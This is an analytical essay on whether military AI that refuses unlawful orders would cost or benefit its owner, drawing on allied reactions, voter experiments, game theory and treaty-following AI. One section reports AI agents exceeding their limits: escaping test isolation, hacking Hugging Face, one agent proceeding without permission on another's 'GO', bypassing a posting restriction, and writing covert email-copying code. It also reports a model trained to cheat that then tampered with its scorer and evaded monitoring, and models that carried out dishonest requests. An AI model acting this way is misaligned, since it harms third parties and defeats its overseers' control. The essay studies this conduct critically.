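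Pressure to remove the legal check would probably be greatest in a long war that was going badly, because that is when Downes found democracies most likely to attack civilians. A government in that position might switch the check off, hoping to save its own soldiers. Germany expanded its submarine campaign in 1917 with a similar hope, and the United States entered the war that April.

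## What do allies and voters give or withhold over lawful conduct?

Even if its conduct doesn't bring a new enemy into the war, a state that fights unlawfully can lose some of the help its allies supply, such as intelligence, weapons and airfields, or the support of its own voters. The case against refusal assumes that restraint brings no benefit to offset its military disadvantage, so the size of these losses matters. British military doctrine treats them as serious. Sari and Evans (2026) explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that the doctrine links lawful conduct to legitimacy, the belief at home and abroad that a war and the way an army fights it are justified.

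### What the law asks of allies

Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions commits states to "respect and ensure respect" for the rules. Governments disagree about what "ensure respect" requires. On the broadest reading, which the International Court of Justice has endorsed, every state must try to prevent or stop violations by every other state. Britain rejects that reading. It accepts a duty to ensure that everyone within its jurisdiction follows the rules, but no duty to make other states comply. Sari and Evans take the duty Britain accepts to cover companies that build military AI.

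Under a separate rule, Article 16 of the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state shares responsibility for another's unlawful act if it knowingly assists the act and the same obligation binds both states. Sharing intelligence can count as assistance. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* gives the example of sending a boat's location to a state that will use it for a lethal strike. Most disputes are about what the assisting state knew. Human rights law may set a lower threshold, under which consciously risking assistance to an unlawful act would be enough, but this is unsettled.

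The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires a party to refuse an arms export if it knows the arms would be used for war crimes, or if it finds an overriding risk of serious violations. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. Britain's licensing rules bar exports where there is a "clear risk" that the goods might be used in a serious violation of the law of war. Military AI falls under the same controls.

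These rules mostly require an ally to stop helping a lawbreaker, which explains why allies tend to withhold particular kinds of help and keep the rest of the relationship unchanged. Only common Article 1, on its broadest reading, might require an ally to punish the lawbreaker.

Individuals can also be liable under Britain's Geneva Conventions Act 1957, which makes it a crime to aid a grave breach, such as knowingly launching a disproportionate attack. Sari and Evans warn that this could apply to the staff of a company that supplies AI to British forces.

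### Intelligence on boats in the Caribbean

Since September 2025, US forces have been destroying boats that Washington accuses of carrying drugs. That November, CNN's Bertrand (2025) reported in *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* that Britain had stopped passing on intelligence about suspected boats because it believed the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit. According to Just Security, the halt had begun more than a month earlier.

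Other partners also set limits. Canada told the United States not to use its information for the strikes. Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro, ordered his law enforcement agencies to suspend dealings with US security agencies until the attacks stopped. The heads of the two Dutch intelligence services had already said in October that they were sharing less with the United States, including on Russia. Himes and Castro (2025), two Democrats in Congress, cited the Dutch remarks alongside the British and Colombian decisions in a letter to the director of national intelligence. But the Dutch officials gave broader reasons for sharing less, citing the politicisation of intelligence and human rights violations.

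Neither government has confirmed the reported British halt. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the report false without explaining why. In December a British minister told the House of Lords that Rubio and the Foreign Secretary had both dismissed the reports (Parallel Parliament, 2025), but he would not discuss intelligence matters in detail.

The loss of British intelligence seems to have had little military effect. The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks* quotes a New York Times report in which US officials said that losing it would not seriously undercut their operations. Colombia mattered far more. It supplied about 85 per cent of the actionable intelligence that the US task force for the region used between January 2024 and June 2025, according to figures cited by a Democratic congressman.

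The strikes continued anyway. They had killed 83 people when Just Security published its analysis in late 2025, and at least 231 in 69 strikes by September 2026, according to CBS News' *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean*. The toll reached at least 246 after a strike on 30 November, according to an AP count in Hindustan Times' *Six killed as US strikes ‘narco-trafficking’ vessel in Caribbean*. Britain also did not withdraw entirely. Overton (2026), in *UK military personnel served on US warships during Caribbean strikes*, reported that British personnel served on US warships in the Caribbean during the strikes, citing defence ministry records obtained by the charity Action on Armed Violence.

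It is also unclear whether a system that can refuse orders would have prevented the quarrel. The Trump administration claims to be in an armed conflict with drug cartels. Just Security's contributors reply that no such conflict exists, so the law of war does not apply and the strikes are arbitrary killings under human rights law. A machine that accepted the president's claim of an armed conflict and checked only the law of war might have approved most of the strikes. It would have been more likely to refuse the second strike in the attack of 2 September 2025, which killed two survivors, because the law of war forbids attacks on the shipwrecked. According to CBS News' sources, the survivors were waving overhead.

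### Arms for Israel

British and German limits on arms for Israel during the war in Gaza are a closer match, because the two governments imposed them in response to how the war was being fought.

On 2 September 2024 Britain suspended about 30 of its roughly 350 export licences for Israel, citing a clear risk that the equipment might be used in serious violations of the law of war. It exempted F-35 fighter parts supplied to a shared international pool, arguing that it could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole programme. The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq challenged the exemption, but the High Court rejected its case in June 2025, ruling that the decision belonged to ministers and Parliament. The suspension was still in force a year after it began.

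Germany restricted exports later than Britain and for a shorter time. On 8 August 2025, after Israel's security cabinet approved a plan to take Gaza City, Chancellor Friedrich Merz announced that Germany would approve no further exports of equipment that could be used in Gaza. His government lifted the limit on 24 November, a few weeks after a ceasefire. Merz had cited civilian suffering and doubts about the plan but had not accused Israel of breaking the law, so the case is weaker evidence than Britain's that legality affects allies' support.

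Courts have ruled differently on arms exports to Israel. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the Netherlands to stop sending F-35 parts to Israel because of the risk of serious violations. The Dutch supreme court returned the decision to the government in October 2025. In April 2024 the International Court of Justice declined to order Germany to halt its exports, but reminded all states of their duties when they supply arms to a country at war.

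The United States, which provides about two thirds of Israel's imported major weapons, kept supplying them, so Israel could continue the war despite losing some components and some diplomatic goodwill.

### Bases for the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Britain had already turned down an American request to use RAF Fairford in England and the island base of Diego Garcia, because a pre-emptive attack could break international law. CNN's Lendon attributed this to government sources quoted in the British press.

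Britain's refusal lasted a day into the war. On 1 March Prime Minister Keir Starmer allowed the Americans to use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles that threatened countries in the region. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, stood by his decision to stay out of the first strikes, but told Parliament that Iran had since attacked Gulf states that had taken no part and that some 300,000 British citizens were in the region. According to House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*, his government extended the permission on 20 March to missile sites used against ships in the Strait of Hormuz. His successor, Andy Burnham, kept the arrangement in July, but Britain had declined requests to fly offensive B-2 bomber missions from Diego Garcia, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Approves US Use of UK Bases for Iran Strikes*.

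Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) doubts that the defensive limit could work in practice. American pilots would have to spare launchers that threatened their own comrades, and it may be impossible to tell in advance which launcher will fire at whom. Iran did not accept the distinction either, and in July its foreign ministry called the British permission an act of aggression (Demir, *Iran condemns UK decision to allow US use of bases for attacks*, 2026). A host state thus has a practical reason to care about the law, since the other side may treat its bases as targets. But Iran also struck Gulf states that host US forces, even though they insisted they had not allowed attacks from their soil.

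Spain withheld much more. It closed the Rota and Morón bases, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez told parliament that he had rejected every flight plan connected with the war, "including those for refueling aircraft" (The Aviationist, 2026). AP (2026) reported that by 30 March Spain had shut its airspace to US planes involved in the war, which its defence minister called "profoundly illegal". The ban also covered US aircraft based in Britain and France. The US dropped the idea of stationing heavy bombers in southern Spain after the Spanish government insisted on international legal backing, according to El País, as cited by TRT World.

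The United States worked around at least part of Spain's refusal. Fifteen of its aircraft left the two Spanish bases within days, and at least seven landed at Ramstein in Germany, according to flight-tracking data in Reuters' *Spain refuses to let US use bases for Iran attacks* (2026). President Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain, but the European Union negotiates trade deals for all its members, according to OPB's *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain* (2026). No public estimate exists of how much extra fuel the detours used or how many missions were lost.

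Two other refusals are weaker evidence. France stopped Israel from flying American weapons through French airspace, sources told Reuters (Al-Monitor, 2026), but the government gave no public reason. Italy turned US aircraft away from Sigonella in Sicily because nobody had asked for permission to land, according to the Washington Examiner's *Italy refused US war planes access to airbase*.

Britain and Spain objected to the decision to go to war, not to the choice of targets. Human Rights Watch (2026) made the same distinction in its letter to Britain's attorney general, asking only about possible British involvement in violations during the fighting. When a member of Parliament asked in April how ministers were helping to ensure that US strikes from British bases complied with the law of war, the government replied that it does not comment on other countries' operations, according to Parallel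 Parliament's *Iran* (2026). Even if refusal-capable weapons had made every American strike lawful, Spain would not have opened its runways, because it objected to the war itself.

### Who can afford to lose an ally's help

When an ally refuses access, a country with bases on several continents can move its aircraft elsewhere, and one with a huge economy can threaten the ally. The United States has done both. AP reports that France and Italy closed their airspace to an American raid on Libya in 1986, and that Turkey refused to let US troops invade Iraq from its territory in 2003. Both operations went ahead.

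Smaller states have fewer alternatives to allied support. Ukraine, for example, fights with weapons that foreign parliaments pay for and foreign officials license. In August 2026 it gave Britain access to battlefield data for training military AI in exchange for support from British research and industry (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026, *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*). A record of unlawful strikes by its machines would probably hurt Ukraine more than the boat strikes have hurt the United States. So the reward for lawful conduct is likely to be largest for the states that depend most on others and smallest for the United States, the superpower at the centre of the debate about refusal.

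Allies that depend on a state are also less able to penalize it. Britain relies on American technology, and Cole and Wilkinson report worries in Westminster about a "kill switch" in American systems. A government with that worry will hesitate to cut off intelligence to the United States.

Whether allies penalize a state for unlawful conduct also depends on whether they care about the law. Iran supplied Russia with drones, and North Korea sent it shells and soldiers, while Russia was bombing Ukrainian cities.

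### What voters will accept

Chatham House's *Starmer's handling of Trump and Iran reflects public opinion* (2026) credits the prime minister with following British public opinion. But people can oppose a war for reasons that have little to do with law, such as fear of being drawn in or dislike of the president who started it. Researchers isolate the effect of legality by describing the same use of force to randomly chosen groups and telling only some of the groups that it is unlawful.

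The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Geoffrey Wallace tested how criticism of drone strikes affects American support for them. Support fell when respondents read legal criticism of the strikes, while criticism of their military effectiveness made much less difference. Wallace had earlier found that telling Americans about international rules against torture reduced their support for it.

Survey results change when respondents have to weigh civilians against their own soldiers. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran in which 20,000 more Americans would die. Nearly 60 per cent approved of ending it with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the experiment, but found that most respondents thought it wrong to target civilians. They judged that a majority would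 probably oppose the bombing if the scenario included a discussion of the laws of war.

These experiments suggest that legality influences voters when someone raises it, but that they give it much less weight than their own soldiers' lives. That fits Downes's finding that democracies attack civilians when desperate. However, the experiments measured survey answers rather than votes, and in a real war respondents would also hear the government's lawyers insist that the strike was lawful.

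Lawful conduct may also reduce foreign voters' support for attacking a state. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks found that people in the United States and Britain were less willing to support an attack on a country that respects human rights. They told participants how the country treated its own people, so it is uncertain whether a reputation for lawful warfare would protect a state in the same way.

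### What refusal by machines would add

Allies in these cases reacted to what another state did, and none asked what its software would refuse. A system that can refuse unlawful orders would therefore earn support mainly by preventing violations, and it can prevent only those it can recognise. Cole and Wilkinson describe a US strike on a school in Iran in which an algorithm reportedly picked the target from outdated information and human reviewers missed the mistake. A UN fact-finding mission considers the strike a potential war crime. A legal check using the same outdated information would also have approved the strike, but one with a current list of schools might have stopped it.

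AI that refuses unlawful orders could also make it easier to share weapons and data. British officials who apply the "clear risk" test to an export of military AI have to judge how the buyer might use it. Built-in refusal would lower the risk of unlawful use, provided the buyer could not easily remove it.

Canada shares intelligence with the United States on condition that it not be used to help destroy boats, but it depends on American officers to honour that condition. A targeting system could enforce it by refusing to use Canadian data in a strike. This would be more like a limit set by a vendor than a refusal of unlawful orders, because an ally's wishes may be stricter than the law, and it could prevent some strikes the Americans consider lawful. According to Just Security, diplomatic assurances would probably do little to protect a country that shares intelligence, because after so many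 strikes it cannot plausibly claim ignorance. A technical block that the country could inspect ought to count for more than a promise, but few armed forces would welcome the inspection.

A public commitment to use military AI that refuses unlawful orders would have some value of its own, because a government that switched off the refusal check in wartime would create a dated record of the decision that its critics, and possibly a court, could use. That record also gives a cautious ministry a reason never to make the commitment.

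Allies would also have to agree on when a system should refuse. Sari and Evans note that nobody has settled whether a "high" level of certainty about a target means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. If one country's drones refuse below 0.98 and its partner's below 0.72, the partner will attack targets that the first country's drones have refused. Coalitions already manage similar disagreements between people by letting national officers keep their own aircraft out of strikes that their government considers unlawful, but with machines these disagreements would arise faster and more often.

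### What allied governments require of military AI

Governments have promised to use military AI lawfully but have said less about what that requires. NATO's AI strategy, first adopted in 2021, commits members to develop and use AI in accordance with the law of war. More than 30 states have endorsed a political declaration on military AI that affirms the same principle. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 159 to 2, with five abstentions, to affirm that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems.

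Britain has gone into more detail, mostly about ethics. Its defence ministry has five principles for military AI (human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability), and a directive called JSP 936 turns them into requirements. In the directive's section on law and ethics, Sari and Evans counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. The ministry tells developers to get their own legal advice, but small firms can seldom afford it, and the law leaves many points for the British government to decide. None of the requirements that Sari and Evans describe obliges a system to refuse an unlawful order.

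Britain reviews new weapons for legality under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. But a program that only advises a commander may not count as a weapon or a method of warfare, so the mandatory review may not cover systems that recommend targets. When companies develop weapons with private money, the review may come when the design is almost finished.

The government's own researchers have come close to asking for AI that refuses. A training card developed with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory describes an AI system that recommends a strike based on flawed data about where civilians are, and the strike causes excessive harm. The card suggests that the commander might have reconsidered if the system had stressed the limits of its data or required further checks before recommending an attack. Requiring further checks would be a mild form of refusal. Sari and Evans agree that such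 systems must show their users enough to judge whether an output is lawful, but add that a system's failure to do so does not excuse the commander, who would have broken the law by relying on it without that information.

They also predict that if the ministry leaves legal questions until late, it will have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system it cannot lawfully use. They expect that the more urgently the armed forces need the system, the louder the calls will be to cut legal corners for fear of adversaries who ignore the law.

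## Does an opponent gain from AI that never refuses?

A military AI that never refuses an order does benefit its owner, but one that refuses only unlawful orders would provide many of the same benefits. People who call for cutting legal corners usually assume that adversaries gain by ignoring the law. For military AI, that would mean an unrestricted system makes its owner stronger.

### What a ruler gains

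Machines don't hesitate out of pity or fear, and they don't tell journalists what they have done. An army of machines that never refuse orders would have nobody like Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between US soldiers and the Vietnamese villagers they were killing at My Lai in 1968, and then reported the massacre to his superiors.

Machines also don't mutiny out of exhaustion. In October 1918, German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British, and their mutiny grew into a revolution that ended the monarchy. The planned battle did not violate the law of war, so ships run by AI that refuses only unlawful orders would have sailed, as would ships run by AI that never refuses. An AI that can refuse also wouldn't go to the press, though its log of refused orders could embarrass its owner if leaked.

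Removing refusal therefore adds only two benefits. The system never blocks a lawful strike by mistake, and it carries out unlawful orders that a soldier might refuse. Evidence from past wars gives little reason to think unlawful orders help much against a foreign enemy. Such orders matter more to a ruler who may have to order his troops to fire on his own people.

In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army into Beijing against protesters. The Communist Party replaced him, and his former army took part in the killings that June. A ruler can replace one general, but an order to shoot passes through many people. If it passes through five, each with a 90 per cent chance of obeying (an invented figure), it will be carried out only 59 per cent of the time. With one officer and a machine that always obeys, the chance is 90 per cent. In practice, refusals also spread, because soldiers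 who see others refuse feel safer doing the same. So a ruler who already doubts his troops gains the most from machines that never refuse.

An opposing leader also has reason to fear machines that never refuse, because they obey whoever controls them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. Commanders of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the resistance had gathered, and the coup collapsed within days. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, so unrestricted machines would probably have accepted their orders. *Treaty-Following AI*, a law paper, warns that agents loyal to particular officials could cause "ruinous and destabilizing power struggles".

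### Experiments with dishonest instructions

In 13 experiments on cheating for small sums of money, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether machines carry out instructions that people refuse (*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, *Nature*, 2025).

In one set of experiments, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent to report ten die rolls on their behalf. Each report earned between 1 and 6 US cents, depending on the number, so a dishonest participant could tell the agent to report a six every time. The researchers gave the instructions to 975 other people and to language models. The human agents could earn a bonus by following the instructions, so refusing cost them money. A second set used a tax game, in which participants earned income and then had to declare it, with a 35 per cent tax going to the Red Cross.

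The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary from the institute that led the research, gives the share of fully dishonest requests that each group carried out:

| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Declaring income for tax | 26% | 61% |

Both people and GPT-4 followed honest instructions in the die-roll task more than 96 per cent of the time, so the people who refused to cheat were not simply careless. Three newer models behaved much like GPT-4. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the fully dishonest requests, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent.

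We can't predict from these rates what would happen in an army. Soldiers train to obey and face prison for disobeying, which should make them more compliant than paid volunteers, but shooting a prisoner is far worse than lying about a die roll. Models also respond differently to the two kinds of request, and most of those Mavi and colleagues tested usually refused open requests for war crimes. An owner who wanted a model to commit war crimes reliably would probably have to train away some of that reluctance.

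The experiments also examined how honest people are when they hand a task to a machine. About 95 per cent reported honestly when they did the task themselves, compared with about 75 per cent when they had to write explicit rules for a machine and about 15 per cent when they only had to set a dial between accuracy and profit. Vague goals let people get a dishonest result without asking for one. A commander could give a similarly vague goal by telling a system to stop all attacks from a district by Friday and leaving the method to the machine. However, when people wrote ordinary instructions, they asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to in the die-roll task, and only slightly more often in the tax game.

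Köbis and colleagues then tried to make the models refuse. A blunt ban on misreporting the die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked better than general reminders about honesty. GPT-4, the oldest model, was the easiest to restrain. A ministry that buys a general-purpose model and adds only a broad instruction to behave ethically may therefore end up with a nearly unrestricted system without setting out to build one.

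### Orders that nobody checks

Refusal also protects the person giving the order. If an officer enters a hospital's coordinates by mistake, a system that can refuse and has a good map will stop the strike, while an unrestricted one will destroy the hospital and the system's owner will have to explain the attack.

An enemy might also forge an order. *Treaty-Following AI* lists several ways outsiders could hijack an AI agent, including false identity certificates and hidden instructions in the material it reads. An unrestricted system can still check that an order comes from an authorised user, as the first stage of Grimal and Pollard's design does. But if an attacker gets past that check, the system has no other safeguard against an order to commit a massacre. A legal check would stop forged orders only if they were unlawful. A fake order to hold fire or abandon a bridge would pass it, and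 could do more military damage.

A state whose AI never refuses may also have to answer for what the AI does. When a soldier commits a crime without orders, his government can show its disapproval by court-martialing him. It cannot court-martial a machine, and other governments are unlikely to accept that nobody is to blame. Lawyers have not settled whether an AI agent's acts legally count as those of the state that deploys it. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that they should. If they do, an injured state could respond with countermeasures that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a treaty or imposing sanctions that break a trade agreement.

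Some practitioners make a broader version of this point. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the US agency that analyses satellite imagery recalls a film in which a Soviet captain switches off the safety features on his torpedoes and one of them sinks his own submarine. But he is mainly asking for better testing of military AI, which a state could do without adding a legal check to the AI.

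### The loyal-but-lawless argument

The same paper makes a less obvious argument about agents that serve their government faithfully but will break a treaty or a law when doing so would help it. Because these agents choose their own methods, they might commit violations that nobody ordered. Other governments could not tell whether the government had ordered a violation, and would tend to assume the worst. A government that sincerely meant to keep a treaty would then struggle to prove it, and its rivals would have less reason to sign one.

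Human officials also break treaties without permission. The paper gives five reasons why lawless agents would make this worse. They would not share many people's moral objections, would be less likely to leak, and would not fear foreign sanctions or prosecution. They would also be less deterred by domestic courts or the risk to their careers, and might be better at hiding what they did and for whom. Nearly the same qualities make such agents attractive to an owner who wants to break the law, so the owner cannot easily get the benefits without also attracting suspicion.

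The argument depends on how much freedom the agents have. An agent that pursues a broad goal for several weeks leaves far more doubt about who chose a target than a missile that flies to coordinates an officer entered. The paper cites in support experiments by Köbis and colleagues, which show that machines carry out dishonest requests more readily than people do, and that people can get machines to cheat by setting vague goals, without asking for it. The experiments did not test whether outsiders blame the owner.

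The argument also assumes the AI's owner wants to be trusted. A state planning a surprise attack may prefer to keep its enemies uncertain, as Russia did in 2014 when it sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea and denied they were Russian. The paper accepts that treaties would partly survive, because governments would still worry about their reputations and about rivals breaking the rules in return.

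The paper's answer is agents that refuse to break a treaty. A state could also reduce the suspicion by giving its agents narrower tasks and keeping records that others could inspect. An unrestricted system under tight human control would worry neighbouring states less than one that plans its own operations.

### Agents that exceeded their orders in 2026

Lawless agents might also be disloyal. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. It gave them weaker safeguards than its public products have and tried to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the test answers. An independent review by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked the platform, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700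 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed" by AI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Most of the agents gained no extra marks from the break-in because they already had the right answer. One agent noted in its written reasoning that it lacked permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. It then went ahead because another agent, which had no authority over it, posted "GO". Other agents served their owner's interest by refusing to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

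OpenAI had met a milder form of the problem earlier. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had told to post its results only on an internal channel. The model got around its restrictions and posted the results on a public site because the benchmark's rules called for that. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions. OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it to a limited group, with closer monitoring. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that another agent had written programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

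Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises that should have been offline. A partner had mistakenly left the exercises connected to the internet, and the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued the task recklessly and explained away evidence that their targets were real, but it found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise. When researchers replayed one incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The model in the most serious incident stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

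Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that British government testers also saw agents from both companies take unauthorised actions online.

These agents pursued an assigned goal past the limits their owners had meant to set, rather than mutinying as a soldier might. In a war, that could mean attacking a neutral country's ship because it was carrying something useful. The companies' protections also worked when the companies used them. OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when it ran them with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions.

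A rival could copy those protections without making its AI check whether orders are lawful. American banks have similarly restricted which systems their AI agents can reach and how long the agents can work, according to Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026). So the incidents are better evidence of the risks of careless control than of the risks of ignoring the law.

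The two may be hard to separate in training, however, because an agent that stops when a target is out of bounds uses much the same ability as one that stops when a target is unlawful. An owner who trains a model never to refuse may weaken both. An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that training that rewards success by any means carries a further risk. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model attacked systems outside its assignment, tampered with the mechanism that scored it, and tried to evade its owner's monitoring. Nobody has published a similar test of a military model with its legal refusals removed.

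### Short wars, long wars and repression

Unrestricted systems are most useful in a short war. If the enemy jams communications in the first hours, no officer can reinstate a strike that a refusal-capable system has wrongly blocked, while an unrestricted system will fire. Any advantage from unlawful attacks comes at once, but courts, allies and trading partners take months to respond. The owner's main immediate risk is that an enemy who has found a way to send false orders will probably use it in the opening days. The owner also has to be right about how long the war will last. In February 2022 Russia expected to take Kyiv within days, and it was still fighting years later.

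In a long war, rare errors add up. Suppose an unrestricted system commits one serious violation that nobody ordered in every 10,000 actions (again an invented figure). Over 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one is about 18 per cent. Over 100,000 actions, the owner should expect about ten. The enemy also has time to study the system and learn to deceive it. The owner's promises matter more too, because ceasefires, prisoner exchanges and safe passage for cargo ships depend on each side believing that the other can control its forces. Machines that can refuse unlawful orders share the unrestricted system's advantage of not mutinying, which would be valuable in such a war. An unrestricted system is therefore probably a liability to its owner in a long war unless the owner keeps it under close human control.

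The balance is different when a ruler uses such machines against protesters in his own country. He gets obedience that soldiers might not give him, and protesters are much less able than a foreign army to hijack his systems. They are also unlikely to trust his promises, so he has little credibility to lose with them. Even a machine that refused orders violating the law of war might not stop him, because that law generally does not cover the policing of protests. He would still have to fear that a plotter might seize the controls or that the machines' records might be used against him. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

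This advantage can affect foreign wars indirectly. A ruler who needs fewer soldiers to control his own cities can send more to the front and continue an unpopular war for longer. A law-abiding state could not match this gain by removing refusal from its own weapons, since it does not intend to use them on its citizens.

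## Could rival states commit to AI that refuses?

The argument that refusal helps the other side assumes that rivals will not accept the same restraint. Whether they would depends largely on how much a state gains by being the only one whose AI does not refuse. A simple game shows how large that gain has to be before restraint breaks down.

### A two-state game

Two rival states each choose between refusal-capable and unrestricted systems. The payoffs are invented, and the first number in each cell is State A's payoff.

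| | B fields refusal-capable systems | B fields unrestricted systems |
|---|---|---|
| A fields refusal-capable systems | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fields unrestricted systems | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B's systems can refuse, A gets a payoff of 3 if its own can too and 4 if they are unrestricted. If B's systems are unrestricted, A gets 1 with refusal and 2 without it. A does better without refusal either way, and so does B, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation critics of refusal have in mind.

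The result depends on the temptation payoff, the 4 a state gets for being the only one without restraint. Suppose it is 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. A state whose rival's systems refuse then gets 3 by matching them and 2.5 by dropping refusal, so mutual restraint is stable. It is also stable for both states to drop refusal, because a state facing an unrestricted rival gets 2 by copying it and only 1 by holding back. With these payoffs, a state should choose refusal if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

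The evidence on unlawful attacks suggests that, in a long war, a state would gain fairly little by abandoning AI that refuses while its rival kept it. The gain could be larger in a short war, when nobody has time to reinstate a strike the AI wrongly blocked.

Suppose the temptation payoff is 4 again, and A gets a bonus of 1.5 whenever its systems refuse, to represent what lawful conduct earns from allies and voters. Refusing gives A 4.5 against a refusing rival and 2.5 against an unrestricted one, while unrestricted systems would give it 4 and 2. Refusal is therefore A's best choice whatever B does, as it would be with any bonus above 1. B has no bonus and still prefers unrestricted systems, so the game ends with 2.5 for A and 4 for B. A government that cares only about staying ahead of its rival would dislike this outcome, and relative strength matters a great deal in wartime. But if A copied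 B, its payoff would fall to 2.

Combining the bonus for A with the lower temptation payoff leads both states to adopt AI that refuses, without a treaty. B knows that A will adopt it in any case, and B gets 3 by matching A and 2.5 by not matching.

Rivals also face each other more than once. Suppose the temptation payoff is 4 and each side keeps refusing only until the other stops. A state that drops refusal gets 4 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 3 every round. Keeping refusal is the better choice if the chance of another round is at least one half. If the other side takes four rounds to notice, that chance must be at least 84 per cent.

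### Cutting corners in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between teams building the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. By lowering its safety level, a team therefore raises both its chance of winning and the chance that it causes a disaster if it wins.

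The teams' choices depend on the number of teams, *n*, their enmity, *e*, and the range of possible capabilities, *μ*. Enmity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a team minds losing to another. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), up to a maximum of 1. Two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 each choose 0.5, which gives an even chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety. If instead a third team joins and enmity stays at 1, each team chooses 1/3.

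If a strict legal check takes the place of safety in the model, the temptation payoff from loosening that check will be highest when a slight gain in speed could decide the war and each side sees defeat as ruinous.

The comparison is imperfect, however, because a disaster in the race model hurts every team, while an unlawful strike mostly hurts civilians on the other side. Even a reckless team in the race therefore has some reason to be careful, but a government that loosened the check suffers little unless allies, voters or courts punish it. This is why the bonus for lawful conduct matters so much in the two-state game.

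Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind will give up safety to catch up. Rival states that exchange information about what their AI refuses would therefore be safer disclosing as little as possible about how well it fights.

### What reciprocity achieved in past wars

Reciprocity means keeping a rule because the other side keeps it, and only for as long as it does. James Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) tested how far reciprocity explains conduct in 20th-century wars between states. Morrow compared how well each side kept rules such as those on poison gas, prisoners and civilians.

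Each side's conduct tended to match the other's, most closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Reciprocity therefore explains a good deal, and a shared treaty seems to strengthen it, perhaps because both sides then know what counts as a violation. Reciprocity is not the only influence, since democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than those that had not, while ratification alone made little difference to autocracies. Similar conduct may also have a common cause, such as hatred between the two peoples, which can make both armies brutal even if neither is retaliating.

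States followed the rules against gas better than the rules protecting civilians. A government decides whether to use gas, but any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian. In the Second World War, Germany and Britain both had stocks of gas, but neither used it against the other's troops.

Refusal-capable AI could make the rules protecting civilians more like the ban on poison gas, because a government decides centrally what its software will refuse. But soldiers recognise a gas attack at once, whereas a strike on a hospital looks the same to the victims whether the legal check made a mistake, an officer overrode it or there was none. For reciprocity to work, states need a way to tell these cases apart. Otherwise, one side can mistake an accident for a deliberate violation and abandon its own restraint.

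### How treaty-following AI would work

A government can break a promise about software overnight by replacing the model. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the promise into the AI agents, so that they serve their government loyally but refuse actions that would break a named treaty.

Two or more states would first agree on a text. It could look like any other treaty, but because AI agents can search very long documents quickly, it could also be far more detailed than people would tolerate, with separate rules for particular bases or undersea cables and prepared answers to likely loopholes. The text need not legally bind the states, which could sign a political statement and have their agents treat it as strict law.

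Before accepting a goal or taking a step towards it, the agent reasons through the treaty in writing.

1. It looks for ways in which the goal or the plan might breach the treaty.
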